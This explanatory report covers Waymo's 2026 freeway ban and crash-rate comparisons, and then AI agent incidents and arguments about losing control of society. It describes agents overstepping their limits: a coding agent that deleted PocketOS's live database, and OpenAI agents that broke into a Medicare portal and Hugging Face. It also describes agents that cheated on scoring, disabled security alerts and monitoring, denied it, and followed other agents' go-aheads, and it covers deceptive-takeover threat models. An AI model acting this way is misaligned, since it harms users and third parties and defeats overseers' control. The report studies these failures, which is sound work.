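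In early November three Waymo cars entered a closed part of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV as saying the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, but its cars still drive on ordinary streets.

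On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's signals, but its view of the officer was then briefly blocked. Waymo had finished the update for this second problem on 6 November.

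Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but they are still worrying because the November ones came after the company thought it had fixed the fault. The same may have happened with school buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped buses, and NHTSA is now asking whether the software update failed, since most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had made the change. A company can send new software to every car overnight, but it may need months to learn whether the software works on rare events.

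### How the crash record compares with human drivers

The most useful independent assessment is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Driverless companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report much worse crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the accounts of all the driverless crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. They excluded freeways for both groups because Waymo's driverless cars weren't using them yet.

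| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving one vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers ranged from a 76% lower crash rate in Phoenix to a 35% lower rate in San Francisco. In Austin its rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result. At each city's human crash rate, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over the miles Waymo drove there, compared with Waymo's 64.

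The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles, too few to conclude much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in that distance, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one. The roads also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and the researchers lacked the mileage figures needed to adjust for this.

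Empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate because nobody inside them can be hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Crashes with people on board were more than twice as likely to involve a known or possible injury. If the empty cars had produced injuries at the same rate as the occupied ones, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% below the human rate instead of 81%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of fairly serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap.

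Jang's study shows which vehicle ran into the other, but not how often driverless cars crash, because it doesn't use mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was about eight times as likely to be hit as to hit the other vehicle. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle from behind at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did. They were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower, though that difference could be due to chance. If Waymo's cars braked so abruptly that they caused other drivers to hit them, they would probably be hit from behind at a higher rate than human drivers are.

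Waymo's own figures cover more driving and are more favourable. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (about 3 instead of 58).

The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on how it estimates the human crash rate. It raises police figures to allow for unreported injury crashes, and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco this gives 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27 for the wider urban area. Both adjustments are reasonable, since busy central streets have more crashes. Even against the lower IIHS figure, Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower. That comparison puts Waymo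 at a disadvantage because its count includes any alleged injury, so it still has an advantage over human drivers, though the size is uncertain.

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo staff helped write the study, but its results are hard to dismiss because they agree with those of the IIHS.

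None of this evidence covers driverless freeway driving, where California found the hazard, and it doesn't establish that other companies' cars are safe. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, but its rivals release little or nothing, so outsiders can't calculate the rivals' crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that federal data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

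### Fewer injuries, more disruption

Crash rates don't show how well driverless taxis handle a blackout. If a stalled taxi blocks an ambulance, the delay to the patient doesn't appear in crash statistics because nothing was hit. An average over millions of ordinary miles also doesn't show what a whole fleet will do under unusual conditions.

In February 2026 Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week. Based on Waymo's current injury rate and the two estimates of the human rate, they would have about 3 to 12 fewer injury crashes a week than people driving the same distance. The true reduction is smaller, because some of those miles are extra traffic, such as trips without passengers. Even so, one blackout like San Francisco's would have to do a great deal of harm to outweigh a year of prevented crashes. An earthquake in which hundreds of stopped cars blocked fire engines might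 do that much harm, but there is no record from which to estimate that risk.

Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, even though the company's crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers all benefit from fewer crashes, though they never learn which injuries they avoided. The disruption mostly affects people who didn't choose to ride, such as bus passengers stuck behind a stalled car or a family waiting for a fire engine. Waymo lost an evening's fares in the blackout, while the city's police and firefighters had to move some of its cars. Like the rental-screening company, Waymo therefore pays for only part of the harm. California's freeway ban gives Waymo a stronger reason to prevent failures, because the company loses business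 until it corrects the fault.

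## AI agents that act with a user's permissions

An AI agent that can use someone's files, accounts and passwords can go wrong in many more ways than a driverless taxi. The taxi can misjudge a flood or a closed lane, but it can only drive, while the agent chooses its own steps. A notice from Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), describes a small case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had wanted the classes but hadn't approved these steps, and the assistant couldn't put the other customer back on the list.

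The marketplace seller who automates prices writes the pricing rule, but someone who tells an agent to "fix this code" leaves most of the method to the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent interprets the request, plans the work, picks each action and chooses what to report at the end. It can finish the job and still do something along the way that the user would have forbidden.

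An agent's permissions determine which files, accounts and commands it can use. These permissions are usually much broader than the task requires, so users rely on the model's judgement to stay within the task.

Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in an unwanted way. Some agents had exceeded their authority, some had misreported what they did, and others had wasted time and money. One user complained that watching the agent took several times longer than doing the work. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users about such failures. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who hadn't, but this may be because people can't report failures they missed.

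### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also let its holder delete anything in the company's account with its hosting provider, Railway. The volume held both the live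 data and the backups.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway later recovered the missing data.

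Several things had to go wrong together:

| What went wrong | What would have prevented or limited the damage |
|---|---|
| The agent chose a deletion to solve a login problem | Stopping to ask the user |
| The token allowed far more than its purpose required | A token limited to web addresses or to the test copy |
| Railway carried out the deletion at once | The 48-hour undo period that already applied to deletions on its website |
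| The backups were in the deleted volume | A recent copy elsewhere that PocketOS could restore itself |

Better tokens, an undo period and separate backups would also have protected PocketOS from a careless employee or a faulty script. But the token in that file had caused no harm until an agent went looking for one.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do this. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the easiest one to create gave more access than the work required. Crane's company and Railway each had a reason to stress the other's part. Railway did fix the quickest way to lose data within a week, when Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions requested by a program could now be undone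 for 48 hours too.

The agent was also under written instructions never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that the hosting company's systems have to enforce the limits. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, which Crane calls a confession. The reply may be accurate, but a language model generates such explanations after the event, and they don't have to match what produced the action.

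### Approval fatigue

Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply by itself. A person would then have to approve each one, which helps only if they read the request. When an agent asks too often, its user can stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called *approval fatigue*.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a working day and one request in 2,000 is dangerous. Its user then sees a dangerous request about once a month. If the user catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about six get through for each one caught.

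In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user of an agent has to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. So people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and her colleagues also argue that, over months, people who mostly approve an agent's actions lose the skills they would need to object.

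Training could make careless approvals more common. If a developer counts approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's click rewards the agent as much as a careful reader's does. The agent may then learn to write confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, which users are more likely to approve without checking.

This position paper uses other people's studies to support a recommendation and contains no measurements of its own. Its claim about fatigue is well supported, but a break can cure fatigue. Its claim about lasting damage relies on users' own reports, early brain-activity measurements of people who wrote essays with AI, and research on deskilling, where the colonoscopy studies disagreed. The paper presents the training problem as a possibility and cites no documented case.

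Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That makes the user's job harder, but it doesn't prove that nobody will learn it. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approved more actions automatically, but they also interrupted it more often.

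The paper's remedies include showing related changes together, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and giving the review to somebody who doesn't benefit from the result. Another is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. In the example above, planting nine errors for every real danger would give the user something to find every two days instead of once a month. The employer could also use the results to tell when a reviewer needs a rest. The paper acknowledges that employers could misuse these results to judge their staff. Users may also dislike anything that slows them down.

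### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

An agent can also go beyond its task when nobody is approving its actions. Four cases at OpenAI are unusually well documented because the company could read its agents' records afterwards.

| Case | What people had authorised | What the agents did | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Research on public medical spending, as an internal test | Broke into an Australian government statistics portal | OpenAI, in a later review, by 12 August |
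| Hugging Face, July | Attacks on test software, in isolation from the internet and each other | Worked together and broke into another company's systems and OpenAI's own | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |
| Security alerts, 3 October | Repairs to a testing system, without sending chat messages | Switched off alerts meant for the security team | OpenAI, the same day |
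| Monitoring software, 6 October | Moving a program, with existing code as a model | Removed the program's monitoring and denied it | OpenAI, the same day |

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks began to exchange messages and look for ways to cheat. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

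METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored, in case the scoring program checked how they had obtained their answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, and OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

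OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later, and OpenAI started to shut down the tests on 19 July, after another alert. OpenAI also had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Like Knight Capital in 2012, OpenAI lost operational control of systems it could have switched off, because the people who saw the warnings didn't recognise what they meant.

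The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, did less harm but took far longer to come to light. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no individual patients' data. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government's own systems didn't detect the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators are looking into why.

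Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to trace the delay in reporting the break-in. The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the case by 12 August and told the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI says it was checking the facts between discovering the break-in and reporting it.

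In the October cases, the agents misread ordinary instructions. One was told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and treated that as a reason to stop the security alerts. The other had to make a program match an existing example and removed the monitoring so it would match. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were overzealous or have some tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI also found several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

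These accounts depend heavily on what OpenAI chose to examine and publish. METR's team spent six days on site and had to analyse most of the records with AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Outsiders found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then admitted it hadn't disclosed this and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during tests.

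### Responsibility in teams of agents

OpenAI describes one agent in the Hugging Face attack that noted it shouldn't harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised anything. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part.

People in groups are prone to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member does less about a problem because somebody else might deal with it. Teams of AI agents could have the same weakness. When one agent tells another to go ahead with an action, the second may assume that the first has checked it, while the first may expect the second to refuse if anything is wrong.

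One possible precaution is to make a particular agent responsible for safety, so that it is clear which one should act. On the morning of Knight Capital's failure, 97 emails mentioned an error, but nobody had the job of reading them.

But the agent in charge may make the mistake itself. In the 3 October case, it had passed the repair to a sub-agent, which at first planned to keep the necessary alerts. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the agent in charge then decided that the ban on messages also covered the alerts, and told the sub-agent to stop them. A separate safety agent might have prevented this, but only if it had the authority to overrule the agent that assigned the work.

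### Counting incidents in public posts

Documented cases show what agents can do but not how often they do it. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tries to track the frequency using conversations with AI systems that people share on the social network X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method. The observatory searches for posts that mention AI and suspicious behaviour and include a screenshot or a link to the conversation. Software screens the posts and scores the evidence out of nine. After duplicates are removed, cases that score at least five count as incidents.

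Researchers found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour by AI systems in 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. *Scheming* means covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer doesn't share, and related behaviour includes openly ignoring an instruction. None of the incidents was catastrophic. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

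Growing use of AI might explain the rest. The number of incidents that reach the Observatory is roughly:

*uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that people post*

If people used agents three times as much by March and were 1.7 times as likely to post about an incident, the number of posted incidents would rise 5.1-fold even if agents misbehaved no more often per task. The Observatory doesn't know how much people used AI, so its figures can't show whether agents are becoming less reliable. They are better evidence that the total number of incidents is growing.

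Posts on X can also leave out incidents. Users can post only what they notice, and if Mittal and colleagues' respondents are right, users are most likely to miss the severe cases. Companies rarely publish their internal accidents on social media, and nobody noticed the Medicare break-in for weeks. But posts can overstate the problem too, because people can fake screenshots and a strange story attracts more readers than one about an agent that did as it was told.

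### Faulty access or faulty aims

One explanation for these incidents is that people gave software too much access and too little supervision. The PocketOS incident fits this well, because the agent was trying to repair something and an ordinary limit on the token would have prevented the harm. OpenAI's account partly fits too. The company later found that the instructions and safeguards of its public product could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test.

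The other explanation is that the agents' own aims were at fault. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first written that this was outside their task, so they knew about the limit. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and that one of the models behind the attack had learned to probe its surroundings more and more. In the Medicare case, the prime minister said the agent ran into blocks and found a way around them.

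There is fairly strong evidence that some agents put finishing a task or passing a test ahead of the limits people had set, but much less that agents had goals unconnected with their work. The closest example is OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped pursuing their own tasks and collected access and passwords for the group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint inquiry, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tried to alter records of their work to fool the scoring program. The false denial in October is harder to dismiss, but one false answer isn't enough to tell whether the agent was concealing something or had misdescribed its own work by mistake.

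The choice between these explanations affects how much protection a company gets from limiting access. Its yearly number of lasting losses from unwanted deletions is:

*attempts × share that the agent's access allows × share that nobody can undo*

Suppose a company runs 250,000 agent sessions a year, and an agent attempts an unwanted deletion in one of every 10,000, or 25 times a year. If the agents' permissions allow a fifth of these attempts and half of the resulting deletions are irreversible, the company would average 2.5 permanent losses a year. Stricter permissions that allow only one attempt in 50 would reduce this to one loss every four years, without any change to the model.

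That calculation assumes that a blocked agent stops. If it looks for another way in, it may find a token or faulty program that everybody forgot, and the stricter limits will help less than calculated. A group of agents is more likely to find such a gap, because only one of them has to find it. Even a 100-fold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a single agent had set up the message board that the others joined.

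Limits on access, undo periods and separate backups are worth having under either explanation, because they also reduce the damage from honest mistakes. But an agent with very narrow permissions has to ask its user more often, which brings back approval fatigue. For agents that persist when blocked, the model's behaviour has to change too. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task turns out to be impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

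## The argument that many handovers add up to a loss of control by society

Every failure described so far involved a particular system that somebody could, in principle, have corrected or switched off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose control of society even if no such system malfunctioned. In their account of *gradual disempowerment*, companies, governments and audiences each replace people with machines for sensible reasons, and human influence shrinks as they do. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone planning the outcome.

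### The premises

Jan Kulveit gives the core of the argument in another piece, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Economies, states and cultures suit people mostly because they need people, so we should expect them to suit people less once they don't. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

- Institutions serve people fairly well today, largely because they depend on human work and thought.
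- AI systems will become able to do nearly all of this work, and competition will push institutions to replace people.
- Voting, spending and other deliberate ways of steering institutions will weaken once the institutions no longer need people.
- Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture will make each other worse.
- People won't manage to stop the process before it becomes irreversible.

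Strikes show how being needed protects people. Railway workers can win better pay without persuading anyone that they deserve it, because the trains don't run without them. Similarly, a government that wants to shoot protesters needs soldiers who will obey, and soldiers have sometimes refused. If machines replaced railway workers and soldiers, workers and protesters would have to rely on the law, elections and the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

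The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an earlier version of this argument in the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Christiano argued that it is easier to train machines to pursue what people can measure than what they actually care about. For instance, a police force can train a system to reduce reported crime, which isn't the same as preventing crime. As such systems run more of society, the measured results keep improving while people understand less of what is happening and lose their ability to change it. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions might not correct such errors because they would no longer depend on the people the errors harm.

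### From lower wages to weaker votes

One way this could happen is through taxes. Suppose a country's income is 100 units, with 60 in wages and 40 in company profits. The government takes 40% of wages and 25% of profits. Ordinary households earn all the wages and own a fifth of the companies. AI then triples the country's income, but wages fall to 15.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
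| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax revenue | 34 | 77 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 71% | 8% |
| Ordinary households' income before tax | 68 | 72 |
| Their share of the country's income | 68% | 24% |

The government is now much richer, and hardly any of its money depends on people having jobs. Unhappy workers can do little harm to its budget, but the companies that earn the profits can threaten to move abroad. Ministers therefore have less reason to pay for the schools and hospitals that keep workers productive, and more reason to please the companies. If software also does much of the work of officials and police, fewer people can refuse an unlawful order. Citizens can still vote, but the government has less to fear if it ignores them or changes the rules of the next election.

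The households in this example have suffered *relative* disempowerment. They are slightly richer than before, but their share of the country's income has fallen by almost two-thirds. Income share matters in politics because the bigger spender tends to win at lobbying and advertising. Disempowerment would be *absolute* if people could no longer secure what they need to live, which might happen if AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. In the online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, a longer version of the paper, co-author David Duvenaud compared people to monkeys whose forest lies next to a growing city. Some humans represent the monkeys honestly, and some monkeys even own shares, but the city keeps bidding for the forest until the monkeys have to sell.

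The government could avoid this outcome by paying its extra 43 units to ordinary households, which would raise their income from 72 to 115. People disagree about whether a government that no longer needed these households' work would do so.

### Whether institutions serve people only because they need them

Oil states offer a rough test of the argument. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens, and many such governments are autocracies. Kulveit and colleagues cite these *rentier states* as support. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and remains one. If Norway is the better guide, much depends on how strong a country's institutions are before the money arrives.

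Rich democracies also support millions of people who don't work, including some with severe disabilities who never will, so usefulness can't be the whole explanation. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners once worked and still vote, and that voters chose these programmes in societies where nearly every family depended on wages. That is fair, but it means law, habit and family ties are part of the explanation, and they could outlast the need for labour by decades.

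Being needed doesn't guarantee people much political influence either. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and reported in 2014 that average citizens generally lost when they disagreed with the wealthy or with organised interests. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on most of the questions, so ordinary voters often got what they wanted anyway. American employers needed workers throughout those years, so workers' economic importance may give them less political influence than Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires.

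### Whether owners would keep their power

People who earn no wages can still own capital. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Capable AI systems could invest the money for them. Davidson also expects people with money to shape culture by choosing what to watch and buy, even if machines produce most of it.

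Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so Davidson expects power to become extremely concentrated among humans, and finds it hard to see how the people who run leading states and AI companies would lose power. An AI system is *aligned* if it does what the people it serves want. Davidson guesses that aligned systems disempowering everyone is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned systems. The estimate comes from notes that Davidson calls rough, not from a model. It might also make little difference to the households in the example whether their influence passed to machines or to a few hundred owners.

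Kulveit replied to Davidson that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments would have no income if they lost them. Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership would continue to give owners control. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. This is Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, applied to a whole country.

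However, the British monarchy may be a poor precedent for a quiet loss of power. Another participant in that discussion pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II deposed after they fought Parliament for control. Duvenaud gave a more peaceful example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. The example shows that owners can fall behind even if nobody takes their property. But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, so it leaves open whether machines could take the place of the factory owners.

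### Whether people would see it coming and stop it

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, objected when the paper appeared that AI systems capable enough to replace people should also be capable of warning them. Greenblatt expects people who run companies and governments to ask AI advisers where a change would lead, and to reject changes that would cost them their own power. Self-interest would be enough to make them do this, even without any agreement between rivals. Greenblatt doesn't mind if machines make the decisions, as long as people choose how to spend the proceeds.

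Kulveit thinks this overestimates how freely leaders act. A chief executive or prime minister mostly serves the organisation they lead, and has to keep it growing or in power. An AI system loyal to the organisation might then help it at the expense of the people nominally in charge. Duvenaud adds that even honest advisers might not solve problems that require rivals to cooperate. Duvenaud thinks much depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once.

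A defender of the paper illustrated the difficulty with two competing teams of people and AI systems. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that the humans must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the humans who insisted on staying in charge lose.

How far a team that keeps people in charge falls behind depends on how much doing so slows its growth. Suppose it starts with the same wealth as a team that hands control to machines. If its wealth grows by 8% a year and the other team's by 10%, it still has 37% of their combined wealth after 30 years. If the other team's wealth grows by 50% a year, it has only about one part in 19,000. A law requiring both teams to keep people in charge would remove the disadvantage, but rival countries would have to agree on it or accept the risk of falling behind.

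Davidson thinks a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. Davidson also asks why the economy, the state and culture shouldn't reinforce each other in a good direction, since they start out fairly good. People could use their money and votes to protect their culture and rights. David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, accepts that the three are closely linked but thinks they could just as easily go wrong together, for example if handing power to AI quickly became a popular cause.

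Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the process worse and leave out the strikes, bans and political movements that could slow it. People also act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. So fear of losing control could provoke serious conflict long before machines can replace most workers. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

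This makes a smooth decline less plausible, but the outcome could still be bad. Fear of a rival country could lead a government to hand over military decisions to machines sooner. Jedlička uses history to show that societies resist and redirect technologies, but doesn't estimate how strong the resistance to AI would be.

### What the recorded failures support

The cases in flying, trading, welfare and programming support two parts of the argument well. Firms hand over decisions when competition rewards it, and the people meant to oversee machines often can't or don't. The two competing teams face the same pressure as the rental-screening company whose rival skips review.

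The cases contain almost no evidence about what institutions do once they stop needing people. Robodebt shows that a government can mistreat people who have little power, but it happened in a country that still depended heavily on its workers, so losing that dependence can't have been the cause. A court case also helped end the scheme, although the claimants had no economic leverage over the government.

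Even AI companies still need people for now. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. That figure doesn't measure who decided what to build. In Anthropic's earlier study of coding sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions.

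### Users who let Claude judge for them

Voting and spending can steer society only if people use them to pursue what they value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that individuals were giving up their own judgement to AI. They had Claude models rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

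The researchers looked at whether Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. They rated each conversation's potential for such harm and separately looked for signs that it had occurred.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
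| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me". At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

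The true rates of harm may be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may not come back and say so. The estimates of severe potential could also be too high. Severe ratings are so rare that wrongly flagging one in every 2,000 harmless conversations would account for about two-thirds of them. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels.

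Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to other conversations, so a company that trains its models to win approval has a reason to supply more of them. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed.

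Most of this concerns private life, and the study doesn't show that anyone lost political or economic influence. But it gives some support to the worry that people may willingly let a machine form their opinions, and that competition may encourage them to do so.

### A sudden loss of control

Other researchers expect any loss of control to come suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom popularized an account in which a highly capable AI system pursues its own aims and seeks power because power helps with almost any aim. Such a system would have reason to cooperate while people could switch it off, and to turn against them only once they couldn't. The second half of Christiano's essay describes a related danger, in which systems that seek influence spread through the economy until many fail or rebel at once.

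If this account is right, slow trends are a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Recorded misbehaviour might even decline shortly before a disaster, as systems got better at predicting what people would detect. This also makes the account hard to test, because we would expect good behaviour both from a trustworthy system and from one waiting for a chance to escape oversight. Researchers can stage situations in which a model seems to have that chance, but a model that recognises the test may behave well for that reason.

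The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, and some knowingly went beyond their task, though mostly to pass a test. This is evidence that agents can act together against people's wishes, but not that they have a lasting plan to take power.

The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Davidson considers a takeover more urgent than gradual disempowerment, because people might notice a takeover too late to respond. The two could also combine, because a power-seeking system could take control more easily in a society that had already given machines most of its decisions and lost the skills to do without them.

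### The dispute of November 2026

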